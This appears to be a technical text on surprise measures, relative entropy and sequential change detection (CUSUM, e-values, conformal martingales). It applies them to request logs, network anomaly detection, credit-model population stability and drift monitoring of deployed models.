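Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are two of ten measures that Modirshanechi and colleagues collected from neuroscience and machine learning. Most of the ten have two versions, depending on whether the observer allows for a sudden change in the world when predicting what comes next, which makes 18 definitions in total. The distinction matters for modelling people because participants in experiments by Nassar and colleagues ignored the possibility of a change when they predicted the next number in a sequence,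 but took it into account when they revised their beliefs afterwards.

Modirshanechi and colleagues sort the definitions into four categories:

| Category | What it measures | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How improbable the observation was, or how far it fell from the predicted value | Surprisal, state prediction error, absolute and squared errors, unsigned reward prediction error, minimized free energy |
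| Change-point detection surprise | Evidence that the environment has just changed | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Conflict with a belief, allowing for how firmly the observer holds it | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Information gain surprise | How much the observation changes beliefs or predictions | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

#### Surprise as evidence of change

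Liakoni and colleagues introduced the Bayes factor surprise in 2021. It compares the belief an observer started with, before any data, with the belief the observer holds now:

S_BF(y) = p₀(y)/pₜ(y)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of the observation under the starting belief and pₜ(y) is its probability under the current one. The model assumes that, before each observation, the world has a small probability p_c of changing, and that a change makes everything learned so far obsolete. S_BF is then the likelihood ratio for "the world has just changed" against "it has not". Multiplying it by the prior odds of a change, m = p_c/(1 − p_c), gives the posterior odds, and the posterior probability of a change is

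γ = m S_BF/(1 + m S_BF)

This probability, γ, sets the learning rate. The new belief is a mixture of two updates. One, with weight 1 − γ, adds the observation to everything the observer has already learned. The other, with weight γ, discards the past and updates the starting belief with this observation alone. A larger Bayes factor surprise raises γ, so the observer forgets faster.

Suppose an error message currently appears in one request out of 1,000, and p_c is 1%. If the starting belief also gave it a probability of 1/1,000, S_BF is 1 and γ stays at 1%, so the message is rare but is no evidence of a change. If the starting belief gave it a probability of 1/10, S_BF is 100 and γ rises to 50%. Surprisal, by contrast, falls from 9.97 to 8.97 bits with the higher starting probability, because an observer who allows for a possible change gives the message a probability of 0.01 × p₀ + 0.99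 × pₜ.

#### When experiments cannot tell measures apart

Experimenters who record brain activity or pupil size usually ask which measure of surprise best explains the recordings. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, because either can then explain any pattern as well as the other. For instance, state prediction error is 1 minus the probability of the observation, so it ranks observations in the same order as surprisal. One of these two measures might still fit the recordings better in an analysis restricted to straight-line relationships, but both would have the same rank correlation with the recordings.

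Other pairs of measures become indistinguishable only in certain experiments. If the starting belief makes all outcomes equally probable, p₀ is constant, and S_BF rises and falls with surprisal. Starting predictions are flat in this way in 11 of the 13 task designs that Modirshanechi and colleagues list. Bayesian surprise is not in general a function of surprisal, because it depends on the whole distribution of beliefs. The two coincide when each hypothesis determines the observation, as in Levy's theory. Even where they differ, a small experiment may not have enough data to tell them apart.

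#### Surprise and confidence

Finding a green car with a 5 in its number plate in the next parking space is very unlikely, but it doesn't surprise someone who had no expectation about the car. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, conclude that surprise requires commitment to a belief. They measure commitment as the belief's negative entropy. Their confidence-corrected surprise is the relative entropy D(current belief||naive belief), where the naive belief is what somebody with no prior opinion would form from the observation alone.

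In one of their examples, a company chooses a new chief executive from four candidates, and each of four hypotheses favours a different candidate. Suppose each hypothesis gives its favourite a 99% chance and divides the rest equally among the other three. Colleague A assigns 75% to the hypothesis favouring the first candidate and 25% to the one favouring the second, while colleague C considers all four hypotheses equally likely. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal is 2 bits for both colleagues, because each had given this outcome a probability of 1/4. Their Bayesian surprise is also the same, at 1.90 bits for D(posterior||prior) and 4.18 bits for D(prior||posterior). Only the confidence-corrected surprise differs, at 5.36 bits for A and 4.18 bits for C. The gap of 1.19 bits equals the difference in entropy between their prior beliefs.

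Faraji and colleagues argue that the measure is also quick to compute, because the observer doesn't have to update the current belief first. They use it to drive a learning rule that adjusts the observer's model so that the same observation would be less surprising a second time.

### Eye movements and ratings of sounds

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprise attracts people's gaze. They used 50 video clips, totalling over 25 minutes, that included street scenes, video games and television broadcasts. Eight people took part, with four watching each clip while a camera tracked their right eye. The recordings contained 10,192 saccades, or rapid shifts of gaze. A computer model applied 72 detectors of features such as colour, orientation and motion to small patches of each frame. It then calculated how much new data changed the probabilities, or beliefs, assigned to the simple models that might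 describe each patch.

For every saccade, Itti and Baldi compared the surprise the model computed where the eye landed with the surprise it computed at random places. They did the same for five other measures, and scored all six measures by how far the values at landing places differed from those at random ones. Surprise scored nearly 20% higher than the next best, an outlier-based measure of visual salience, and 60% higher than the local entropy of the image. Overall, 72% of saccades went to places more surprising than average. Where all four viewers looked at the same place, the figure was 84%.

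These results support the idea that people look where something new to learn has just appeared. They do not show whether change of belief is a better measure than surprisal, because none of the five competing measures was the surprisal of the same data under the same model. The entropy measure described the variety of pixel values within a patch, which can stay high in a busy picture that never changes.

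*Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* compared the two measures more directly in 2026. In its experiment, 195 listeners rated the predictability of 300 synthetic sequences of animal calls and noises, each about seven seconds long. With the best settings, average surprisal had a correlation of more than 0.6 with rated unpredictability, while Bayesian surprise reached only 0.25. The difference is curious because the two measures usually rose and fell together within a sequence, with a correlation above 0.9 from frame to frame.

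Asking listeners whether they knew exactly what was coming next may have favoured surprisal, because a listener can understand what kind of sequence they are hearing and still be unable to predict the next sound. The study's version of Bayesian surprise also compared the distribution of recent sounds before and after each new moment, so it measured changes in predictions rather than in beliefs about what was producing the sounds. The paper notes that a different version might do better, and that detecting a brief event that grabs attention is a separate task from rating a whole sequence.

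### Rare events and wrong models in a monitor

A monitor that uses surprisal flags a rare event every time it happens, even if engineers understand it. Suppose a service renews a security certificate in one request out of a million, whether or not anything is wrong. Each renewal has a surprisal of about 20 bits but a Bayesian surprise of 0, because it is equally likely under every hypothesis.

Suppose a monitor of the request log assigns a probability of 99% to a healthy service and 1% to a fault that leaves only A requests. A request of type C has a surprisal of 3 bits but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.01 bits, since it confirms that the service is healthy. Ten A requests in a row have a total surprisal of 6.5 bits, well below the average of 17.5 bits for ten requests to a healthy service. But they raise the probability of the fault from 1% to 91%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 5.6 bits.

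The monitor could still miss the fault if it calculated Bayesian surprise one request at a time. No single A in the run changes its beliefs by more than 0.09 bits, and the ten changes add up to only 0.45 bits. Unlike surprisals, the Bayesian surprises of successive observations do not sum to the value for the whole run, because each one is measured from a belief that earlier observations have already changed. To detect evidence that accumulates slowly, the monitor must compare its current belief with one from well before the run, or accumulate likelihood ratios, as change detectors do.

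This monitor would also miss a fault that makes all four types equally common. The first request that isn't an A rules out the only-A hypothesis. From then on, the monitor assigns probability 1 to the service being healthy, so its Bayesian surprise is 0 for every request, even though this fault raises average surprisal.

Bayes factor surprise can help detect faults that nobody has listed, because it compares the current belief with a fresh start. If the monitor's starting belief gives each type a probability of 1/4, S_BF is 1/2 for an A, 1 for a B and 2 for a C or a D. Its average logarithm is −0.25 bits per request in healthy traffic and +0.25 bits when all types are equally common. A single A is evidence against a change, but a run of As can be evidence for one if the starting belief instead treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally likely. Ten As are then 3.6 times as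 probable after a fresh start as under the healthy model.

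## How does relative entropy set the speed of detection?

Evidence of a fault can build up so slowly that no single request looks suspicious, as happened with the run of As in the request log. A detector therefore has to judge many requests together, and it may still raise false alarms or miss faults. Relative entropy determines how quickly both kinds of error can become rarer as data accumulate, and how soon a detector can notice a change.

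### The best test for a batch of data

Suppose an operator collects n requests and must decide whether they came from the healthy distribution P or from a known fault with distribution Q. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule is to compute the likelihood ratio Q/P for the whole batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. No other rule with the same or a lower false-alarm rate misses fewer faults.

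Adding a possible batch x to the set that triggers an alarm raises the false-alarm rate by P(x) and lowers the miss rate by Q(x). When the false-alarm rate is capped, the best batches to add are therefore those with the highest ratio of Q(x) to P(x). Landsman (2026) proves a closely related form of the lemma in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, showing that the likelihood-ratio test minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates.

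The best rule depends on the fault. The first fault makes all types equally common, and the best test for it on a single request flags C and D. The second fault leaves only A requests, so the best single-request test flags A. With ten requests, the test for the second fault should raise the alarm only if all ten are As. This rule never misses the fault, and its false-alarm rate is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

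### Stein's lemma and Sanov's theorem

Now fix the false-alarm rate, at 1% for example, and let the batch grow. Stein's lemma says that the lowest achievable miss rate falls roughly as

2^(−nD(P||Q))

A miss happens when the test accepts a faulty batch as healthy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the batches that the test accepts must have a total probability of 99% under P. By the law of large numbers, nearly all of the probability under P belongs to batches in which the average of log₂(P/Q) is close to D(P||Q). Each of these batches is about 2^(nD(P||Q)) times less probable under Q than under P, and so is the whole collection. The test must accept most of this collection, as measured by probability under P, so its miss rate cannot be much lower than 2^(-nD(P||Q)). *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) uses the same law in its short proof, and Landsman shows that the exponent is the same for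 any fixed false-alarm rate between 0 and 1.

The lemma gives only the leading exponent, which can be a poor guide for small batches. For the first fault, D(P||Q) is 0.25 bits, so the estimated chance of missing it in a batch of 100 requests is 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million. But the best test with a false-alarm rate of about 1% misses it in about one batch in 6,000. The error in the exponent grows only as the square root of n, so it shrinks relative to the exponent as batches get larger.

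Sanov's theorem concerns the opposite mistake, in which healthy data look faulty. The probability that n requests from P have frequencies close to Q is roughly

2^(−nD(Q||P))

This follows from counting the batches with frequencies Q, of which there are about 2^(nH(Q)). Each has a surprisal under P of n times the cross-entropy, or n[H(Q) + D(Q||P)] bits, so its probability is 2^(−n[H(Q) + D(Q||P)]). Multiplying the number of batches by this probability cancels the entropy and leaves about 2^(−nD(Q||P)). For the second fault the calculation is exact, because only one batch of n requests consists entirely of As, and its probability is 2⁻ⁿ.

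In both results, the first argument of D is the distribution that the data resemble, and the second is the distribution that produced them. The exponent is therefore D(P||Q) for misses, where faulty data resemble P, and D(Q||P) for false alarms, where healthy data resemble Q. For the first fault, both exponents are 0.25 bits. For the second, the exponent is infinite for misses and 1 bit for false alarms.

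An operator can't achieve both exponents in full at once. Landsman presents a theorem by Hoeffding about tests whose false-alarm rate must fall as 2^(−nr). If r is below D(Q||P), the miss rate can shrink to 0, but if r is above D(Q||P), it approaches 1. When the two errors count equally, their sum falls at a slower rate named after Herman Chernoff. For the first fault, this rate is 0.063 bits per request, a quarter of the relative entropy.

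### Page's CUSUM procedure

A fault rarely starts at the beginning of a batch, and an operator wants to know about it as soon as possible. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which updates a running total W with each request:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log₂ [Q(xₙ)/P(xₙ)])

1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Score each new request by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and add the score to the total.
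3. If the total is negative, reset it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

For the first fault, an A scores −1, a B scores 0, and a C or a D scores +1. The requests A, C, B, D, A, C, D give totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3.

The average score is −D(P||Q) before the fault and D(Q||P) after it, here −0.25 and +0.25 bits per request. Without the reset, the total would be near −250 after 1,000 healthy requests, and the fault would have to last for about 1,000 requests to bring it back to 0. With the reset, the total always equals the largest score of any run of requests that ends now, or 0 if every such run has a negative score. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes CUSUM as a likelihood-ratio test that tries every possible starting time for the fault and uses the one with the highest score.

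A threshold of 10 bits guarantees an average of at least 1,024 healthy requests before a false alarm. For a single test that starts at a fixed moment and never resets, the likelihood ratio keeps an average of 1 in healthy traffic, because each request multiplies it by 1/2 half of the time, by 1 a quarter of the time and by 2 a quarter of the time. The probability that the ratio ever reaches 1,024 is therefore at most 1/1,024. If it were higher, an observer who stopped at 1,024 would have an average above 1, which is impossible. CUSUM in effect starts a new test of this kind at every request. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising an alarm, the average wait for the first alarm from any of them is at least 1/α requests.

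After the fault begins, the total rises by 0.25 bits per request on average, so it needs about 10/0.25 = 40 requests to reach the threshold. This log is simple enough that we can calculate the averages exactly. Starting from 0, CUSUM takes 36 requests on average to detect the fault, slightly fewer than 40 because the resets cancel some of the early decreases. The average time to a false alarm is 8,144 requests, about eight times the guaranteed minimum.

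For the second fault, an A scores +1 and any other request resets the total to 0, because the fault produces only As. An alarm therefore requires ten As in a row. The delay is ten requests, or fewer if the healthy traffic ended with one or more As. The average time to a false alarm is 2,046 requests.

### How short can the delay be?

Lorden also asked whether any other procedure could be faster. He measured a detector by its worst case: the average delay when the fault begins at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable history. He then considered every detector whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ. For large γ, none of them can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

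log₂ γ / D(Q||P)

and CUSUM achieves this. In 1986 George Moustakides strengthened the result. If the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm exactly γ, then CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every γ, large or small.

Doubling the average time between false alarms requires one more bit of evidence, which delays detection by about four requests for the first fault and one for the second. A service with a million requests a day needs a threshold of about 20 bits to guarantee an average of at least a day between false alarms. Detection then takes about 80 requests for the first fault and 20 for the second.

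The best procedure depends on the criterion. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times of the change, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal for the average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began.

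Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise false alarms early, if it runs for a very long time on the other occasions. A stricter operator might limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that the detection delay must then grow with the length of the healthy period t, at least in proportion to log(t/α)/D(Q||P). For the first fault, with t at a million requests and α at 1%, this expression equals about 106 requests.

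### When the fault is not known in advance

These calculations assume that the operator knows Q, which is seldom true. One solution, the generalised likelihood ratio, uses whichever Q fits the recent data best. For a stretch of n requests with observed frequencies F, the score is nD(F||P) bits. This score is never negative, and chance patterns can make it large. Four Cs in a row score 12 bits, and five Bs or ten As in a row score 10. Each of these runs is rare in healthy traffic, but the detector would respond to all of them and many others, so it needs a higher threshold.

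For a standard class of models with one unknown parameter, Lorden showed that the increase is small compared with the threshold. The delay therefore still approaches log₂ γ / D(Q||P), whatever the true Q. The extra computation is harder to avoid. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that memory and running time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. A detector can reduce computation by using only a recent window of the stream, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

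The operator can use a mixture instead of fitting Q to the data. This means choosing several candidate faults in advance, running a likelihood-ratio detector for each, and averaging their likelihood ratios. Shin and colleagues show that the average keeps the same false-alarm guarantee. A candidate with a weight of 1/2 needs one more bit of evidence, because its own ratio must reach 2,048 to bring the average to 1,024 if the others contribute nothing.

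| Detector with a 10-bit threshold | Average requests before a false alarm | Average delay if all types become equally common | Delay if only A remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM for equally common types | 8,144 | 36 | No alarm |
| CUSUM for only A | 2,046 | About 1.4 million | 10 |
| Equal mixture of the two | At least 1,024 | At most about 40 | 11 |

Each specialised detector doesn't help detect the other fault. The second takes longer to raise an alarm during the first fault than in healthy traffic, because runs of As become rarer. The mixture detects both faults, but needs about four more requests than the matching specialised detector for one fault and one more for the other.

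A mixture can also cover every possible Q. If it gives equal weight to all sets of four probabilities, it needs 21 As in a row, instead of ten, to reach 10 bits. A stretch of 68 requests with 17 of each type gives it 10.3 bits of evidence, while the detector built for the first fault would have 17 bits. Not knowing the fault delays detection, but the evidence lost grows only as the logarithm of the number of requests, while the evidence itself grows in proportion to that number.

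### Betting against the healthy model

A likelihood ratio is also the factor by which a gambler's money is multiplied. Suppose a bookmaker believes the service is healthy and offers fair odds on the next request. A winning bet on A returns twice the stake, a bet on B four times, and a bet on C or D eight times. If a gambler divides all their money among the four types in the proportions Q, they have Q(x)/P(x) times as much after request x arrives.

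Statisticians call a non-negative score an e-value if its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and makes only fair bets, their wealth after one bet is an e-value, and their wealth over a series of bets is a test martingale. If the service is healthy, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee used a special case of it. Ville's inequality holds even if the gambler changes strategy, as long as they place each bet before the request arrives.

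The gambler's best strategy also leads back to relative entropy. Suppose the requests come from Q but the gambler bets in the proportions R. The average growth of their wealth, in bits per request, is

D(Q||P) − D(Q||R)

The gambler's wealth grows fastest when R equals Q, at the rate D(Q||P). Any other bet lowers the rate by D(Q||R), which measures how wrong the guess about the fault was. If only A requests remain and the gambler bets as if all types were equally common, the rate is 1 − 2 = −1 bit per request, so each request halves the gambler's money. No other e-value can do better, because multiplying P by any e-value gives probabilities that add up to at most 1, and these can serve as R. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) relies on the same upper limit.

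Betting is especially useful when nobody can specify P exactly. Suppose the engineers know only that As make up between 50% and 75% of healthy traffic. A bet on A that returned twice the stake would favor the gambler if the true share were 75%, so the return must be limited to 4/3 of the stake. If a fault leaves only A requests, wealth then grows by log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per request and takes 25 requests to reach 1,024, instead of ten. This rate is the relative entropy from the fault to the nearest healthy distribution. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that the best rate equals this minimum under suitable conditions on the set of healthy distributions, but can be lower without them.

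Shin and colleagues tried such a detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from the 2010–11 season to 2017–18. They looked for a change in the average margin from −1 point or lower to more than +1, and assumed only that no game had a margin above 80 points. Their threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

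Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assume no knowledge of either P or Q. Their method gives each observation a score and ranks it among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, these ranks are uniformly distributed (with ties broken at random) and independent of each other, whatever P is, so a gambler can bet against the ranks having these properties. Earlier methods made one continuous series of bets and could lose so much before the change that the detection delay grew in proportion to the time before the change. The new method starts a fresh series at every observation. In a simulation where the mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, it detected the change about 350 times faster than the continuous series did when the change came at the latest time tested.

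When the method also learns its scores from the data, its delay approaches log₂ γ / D(Q||P), as it would if both distributions were known. This result requires a long period of normal data before the change, because the detector learns what is normal only from that period.

### Faults that average surprisal cannot detect

The first fault gives every type a probability of 1/4, so each type's score, log₂(Q/P), is its surprisal under P minus 2 bits. This gives the four scores of −1, 0, +1 and +1. An alarm for high average surprisal is therefore the Neyman-Pearson test for a fault that makes all types equally common. It is also the best test for milder faults that flatten P in the same way.

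The same alarm cannot detect the second fault, because that fault lowers average surprisal to its minimum. Any threshold low enough to flag a batch of As would also flag every other batch. Collecting more data doesn't help this alarm, although the right likelihood ratio can detect the fault from ten requests.

A second alarm for low average surprisal would catch this fault, but it would miss a fault that leaves the average unchanged, such as a quarter As and three quarters Bs. A CUSUM built for that fault would need about 11 requests to detect it.

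Some faults do not change the distribution of surprisals, so a detector that uses only surprisals cannot detect them. For example, if every D request turns into a C, the distribution stays the same because both types have a surprisal of 3 bits. But the relative entropy of the request types is 0.25 bits, and a CUSUM that scores each C as +1 and resets at every D detects the change after 40 requests on average. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove in general that replacing the data with a numerical score can reduce the relative entropy but never increase it, and that the likelihood ratio between Q and P is the score that preserves all of it.

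## How do monitoring systems use entropy and divergence?

The request log was an easy case, because each request had one of four labels and the operator knew the healthy distribution. Most monitoring systems start with raw events, such as network packets or loan applications. Their designers must choose which features to count, estimate the usual distribution of those features, compare each new batch of events with that estimate, and set a threshold for alerts. Someone must then work out what caused each alert.

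### Choosing features

*Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (Lee and Xiang, 2001) used conditional entropy to choose features. Conditional entropy is the average surprisal of the next event given the events before it. In the healthy request log it is 1.75 bits, the same as the entropy, because earlier requests don't help predict the next one. When events follow a regular order, conditional entropy is much lower, and departures from that order are easier to notice.

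Lee and Xiang studied recordings of the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by sendmail, an email program. They used conditional entropy to measure how uncertain the last call in a sequence of n calls is when the first n − 1 are known, for n from 3 to 19. The entropy fell as n grew and was very small by six or seven calls. Earlier researchers had settled on sequences of six by trial and error.

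Lee and Xiang then trained a classifier to predict the last call. As n grew, its error rate on normal recordings followed the same trend as conditional entropy. It made far more errors on recordings of attacks, and beyond six calls the two sets of error rates did not overlap. Lee and Xiang did not turn these error rates into a single detection rate.

They instead used ordinary entropy to decide how to divide network data. The entropy of a day's connection records was between 5.8 and 7.4 bits but fell to between 3.0 and 3.6 bits when they grouped the records by destination computer. This suggested building a separate model for each computer.

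Estimated conditional entropy can also fall because the log contains too little data. In a log of 1,000 healthy requests, most runs of nine requests occur only once, so each appears to determine the tenth request perfectly. The estimate is then close to 0, although the true value is 1.75 bits. Lee and Xiang guarded against this error by testing their classifiers on recordings they had not used for training.

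### A baseline for network traffic

Observed frequencies make a poor reference distribution when there are many kinds of event. A kind of packet that never appeared in the training data would get a probability of 0, and its first appearance would make the relative entropy infinite.

Gu, McCallum and Towsley (2005), in *Detecting Anomalies in Network Traffic Using Maximum Entropy Estimation*, avoided this problem by fitting a smoother model. They divided packets into 2,348 classes by protocol and destination port, which identifies the service a packet is for. They then looked for the most even distribution that matched the training data on selected features, such as the share of packets sent to a group of ports. Their algorithm added one feature at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the relative entropy from the data to the model, and stopped after 362 features.

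To monitor new traffic, they computed one term of the relative entropy for each class x every second:

F(x) log [F(x)/P(x)]

Here F(x) is the class's share of the observed packets and P(x) is its share in the model. If all four request types become equally common in the request log, these terms are −0.25 bits for A, 0 for B, and 0.25 for both C and D. They add up to the relative entropy of 0.25 bits, and the positive terms show which types have become too common. Gu and colleagues raised an alarm when a class's term exceeded 0.01 in more than 30 of the last 60 seconds.

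They tested the method on traffic entering and leaving the University of Massachusetts, recorded for an hour a day over a week in July 2004. They used one day's traffic for training. On the other six days, the method found 71 of the 75 labelled anomalies among SYN packets, which open connections, and raised one false alarm. For other packets it raised many false alarms, some of them caused by sudden crowds of legitimate users. The detection rate may also overstate the method's performance, because the people who labelled the anomalies had concentrated on the busiest connections, computers and ports, and any small attacks they overlooked would not count as misses.

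### Port scans and floods

In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports on one computer to find a way in, which spreads packets over those ports and raises the entropy of destination ports. In a flood, or denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends one service more traffic than it can handle, which concentrates packets on one port and lowers that entropy.

Suppose a link normally carries 1,024 packets a minute, spread evenly over 16 source addresses, 16 destination addresses and 16 destination ports. Each feature then has an entropy of 4 bits. Now suppose an attack, either a port scan or a flood, adds another 1,024 packets. The scan uses one of the usual source addresses and sends one packet to each of 1,024 new ports at one of the usual destination addresses. The flood sends all its packets to one of the usual ports at one of the usual destination addresses, and gives each packet a different,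 forged source address that is new to the link.

| Traffic | Source addresses (bits) | Destination addresses (bits) | Destination ports (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| With a port scan | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 |
| With a flood | 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Both attacks double the number of packets, so a packet count can't distinguish them, but their entropies differ.

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, tested this idea on three weeks of traffic from each of two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Géant in Europe. For each five-minute interval, they computed the entropies of the source and destination addresses and ports for the traffic between each pair of entry and exit points. Much of the normal variation follows patterns that many pairs share, so they used principal component analysis to remove the ten strongest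 patterns and raised an alarm when the remainder was unusually large. This method combines small changes in several entropies into one larger signal.

On Abilene, entropy and traffic volume together produced 444 detections, of which 258 came from entropy alone and 152 from volume alone. Volume missed all 30 port scans and all 28 network scans, in which an attacker tries the same port on many computers. Lakhina and colleagues inspected the traffic by hand and judged 43 detections, about 10%, to be false alarms. They could not identify another 64, so the true share of false alarms could be as high as 24%.

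They also added recordings of real attacks to normal Abilene traffic, at various intensities. When a worm's scans made up only 0.63% of the traffic between two points, entropy and volume together detected them 80% of the time, while volume alone was ineffective.

Entropy depends only on how concentrated the traffic is, not on which values are common. If the request log changed from (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) to (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2), its entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old one would be 0.875 bits. Comparing traffic with a baseline like that of Gu and colleagues can therefore detect such a change. But an operator can compute entropy for addresses that have never appeared before without first assigning them probabilities.

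### How much divergence does chance produce?

A monitor has to estimate these quantities from a sample, and small samples can mislead it. Suppose the latest 40 requests include ten of each type. Their observed frequencies, F, have a relative entropy of 0.25 bits from the healthy distribution. The G-test measures how often a healthy service would produce a value this large by chance. For n requests and a relative entropy in bits, its statistic is

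G = 2n × ln 2 × D(F||P)

G is twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting distribution and P. For large healthy samples with k types, G follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here, a G of 13.9 with 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the operator checks only one batch, this result is good evidence of a fault. But a million requests a day fill 25,000 batches of 40, and about 78 of those batches would score at least this high even if all were healthy.

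The estimate is also too high on average. The true relative entropy is 0 for healthy traffic, and the estimate can never be negative, so any chance variation raises it. When F is close to P, the relative entropy in nats is roughly half the sum of (F − P)²/P over the types. With n requests of k types, (F − P)² averages P(1 − P)/n for each type, so the sum averages (k − 1)/n and the estimate averages about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. For 40 healthy requests of four types, that is about 0.05 bits.

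The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the batch. A false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 0.14 bits for 40 requests, but only 0.0014 bits for 4,000. The threshold also depends on the number of categories. With 2,348 packet classes, by the same formula, chance alone would produce an average divergence of 0.01 bits even in a sample of 170,000 packets.

Estimated entropy has the opposite bias. It is too low in small samples and rises as the sample size grows. Lakhina and colleagues found that entropy tended to increase with traffic volume, so a busy period can resemble an attack that disperses traffic.

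### The population stability index

Banks encounter the same problem when they use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default. It can take a year to find out whether the predictions were right, so banks check in the meantime whether current applicants still resemble those in the original data. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. If a category's share was P(x) in the original data and is F(x) now, the index is

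PSI = Σ [F(x) − P(x)] ln [F(x)/P(x)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives D(F||P) + D(P||F), in nats. Adding both directions of relative entropy makes the measure symmetric.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index to a 1994 book by Lewis, who advised taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. Other sources use different thresholds. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls a change significant above 0.2, while *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) cites 0.10 as the point at which a model needs recalibration. A model with a value of 0.15 would therefore need recalibration under the credit-risk rule, even though *Metric Hub* would treat the change as minor.

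None of these thresholds depends on the sample size. In a healthy sample, n times the index follows approximately the same chi-square distribution as G. With 50 borrowers in ten categories, the index therefore averages about 9/50, or 0.18, even if nothing has changed. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case with ten equally common categories and found that the index reached 0.25, which would lead the bank to consider replacing a sound model, in 23.6% of samples.

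They also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1. With 500 borrowers, the estimate reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. They present this as a failure to detect the shift, but when the true index is 0.1, a more accurate estimate should fall below 0.25 more often. Whether a shift of 0.1 matters depends on the bank's business.

If a large bank replaces the fixed thresholds with a significance test, the test can flag trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although the index is only 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a change is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether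 the actual change exceeds it.

Empty categories also cause problems for the index. It is 0.35 if all request types become equally common, but infinite if only A requests remain, because the other three types have disappeared. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues give skips categories that are now empty, so the index is 0.35 in the second case too, and the two faults look equally serious. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each category. It is 75% for the first fault and 50% for the second.

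### Monitoring deployed models

A machine-learning model can also lose accuracy when its inputs change, for example because a hospital replaces a scanner or a camera lens deteriorates. Operators often get the correct answers late or never, so they monitor the inputs instead of measuring accuracy directly. A common method gives each input a score, such as the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, and checks whether the scores still resemble those of normal data.

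A conformal test martingale tracks the winnings of a bettor who bets on the ranks of the scores, as in the method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, and raises an alarm when the winnings are large enough. *WATCH* (2025) describes the standard version as a continual test of whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, and builds a monitor for AI systems from a weighted version. A harmless change, such as a new group of users, can also violate exchangeability, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

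If a monitor ranks each new score among all earlier ones, scores from after a shift join the comparison group and make later ones look typical. Researchers call this test-time contamination. Comparing every input with a fixed reference set avoids it, but a finite set only approximates the distribution of normal data. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* allows for this error by charging a fee on every bet, with a larger fee for a smaller reference set. When ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, normal data have an average rank of 0.5. With 1,000 reference inputs and 95% confidence in the reference set, bets become profitable only if the average moves more than about 0.043 from 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, it must move more than about 0.014.

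Fees also drain the bettor's money during a long normal period. The median detection delay of an earlier monitor with a fixed reference set grew about ninefold when 4,000 normal inputs came before the shift. The new method limits this loss by dividing the initial money among bettors who start at different times. In tests on synthetic data and artificially corrupted photographs, it detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs two to five times faster than earlier conformal monitors did.

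These bets concern only the average rank, so they would miss a shift that increased the numbers of high and low scores equally. Detecting such a shift requires a different bet.

### How many alerts are real?

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one case in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a detector flags 99% of anomalies and 1% of normal cases. In a million cases, it flags 99 of the 100 anomalies and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal cases. About 1% of its 10,098 alerts are real.

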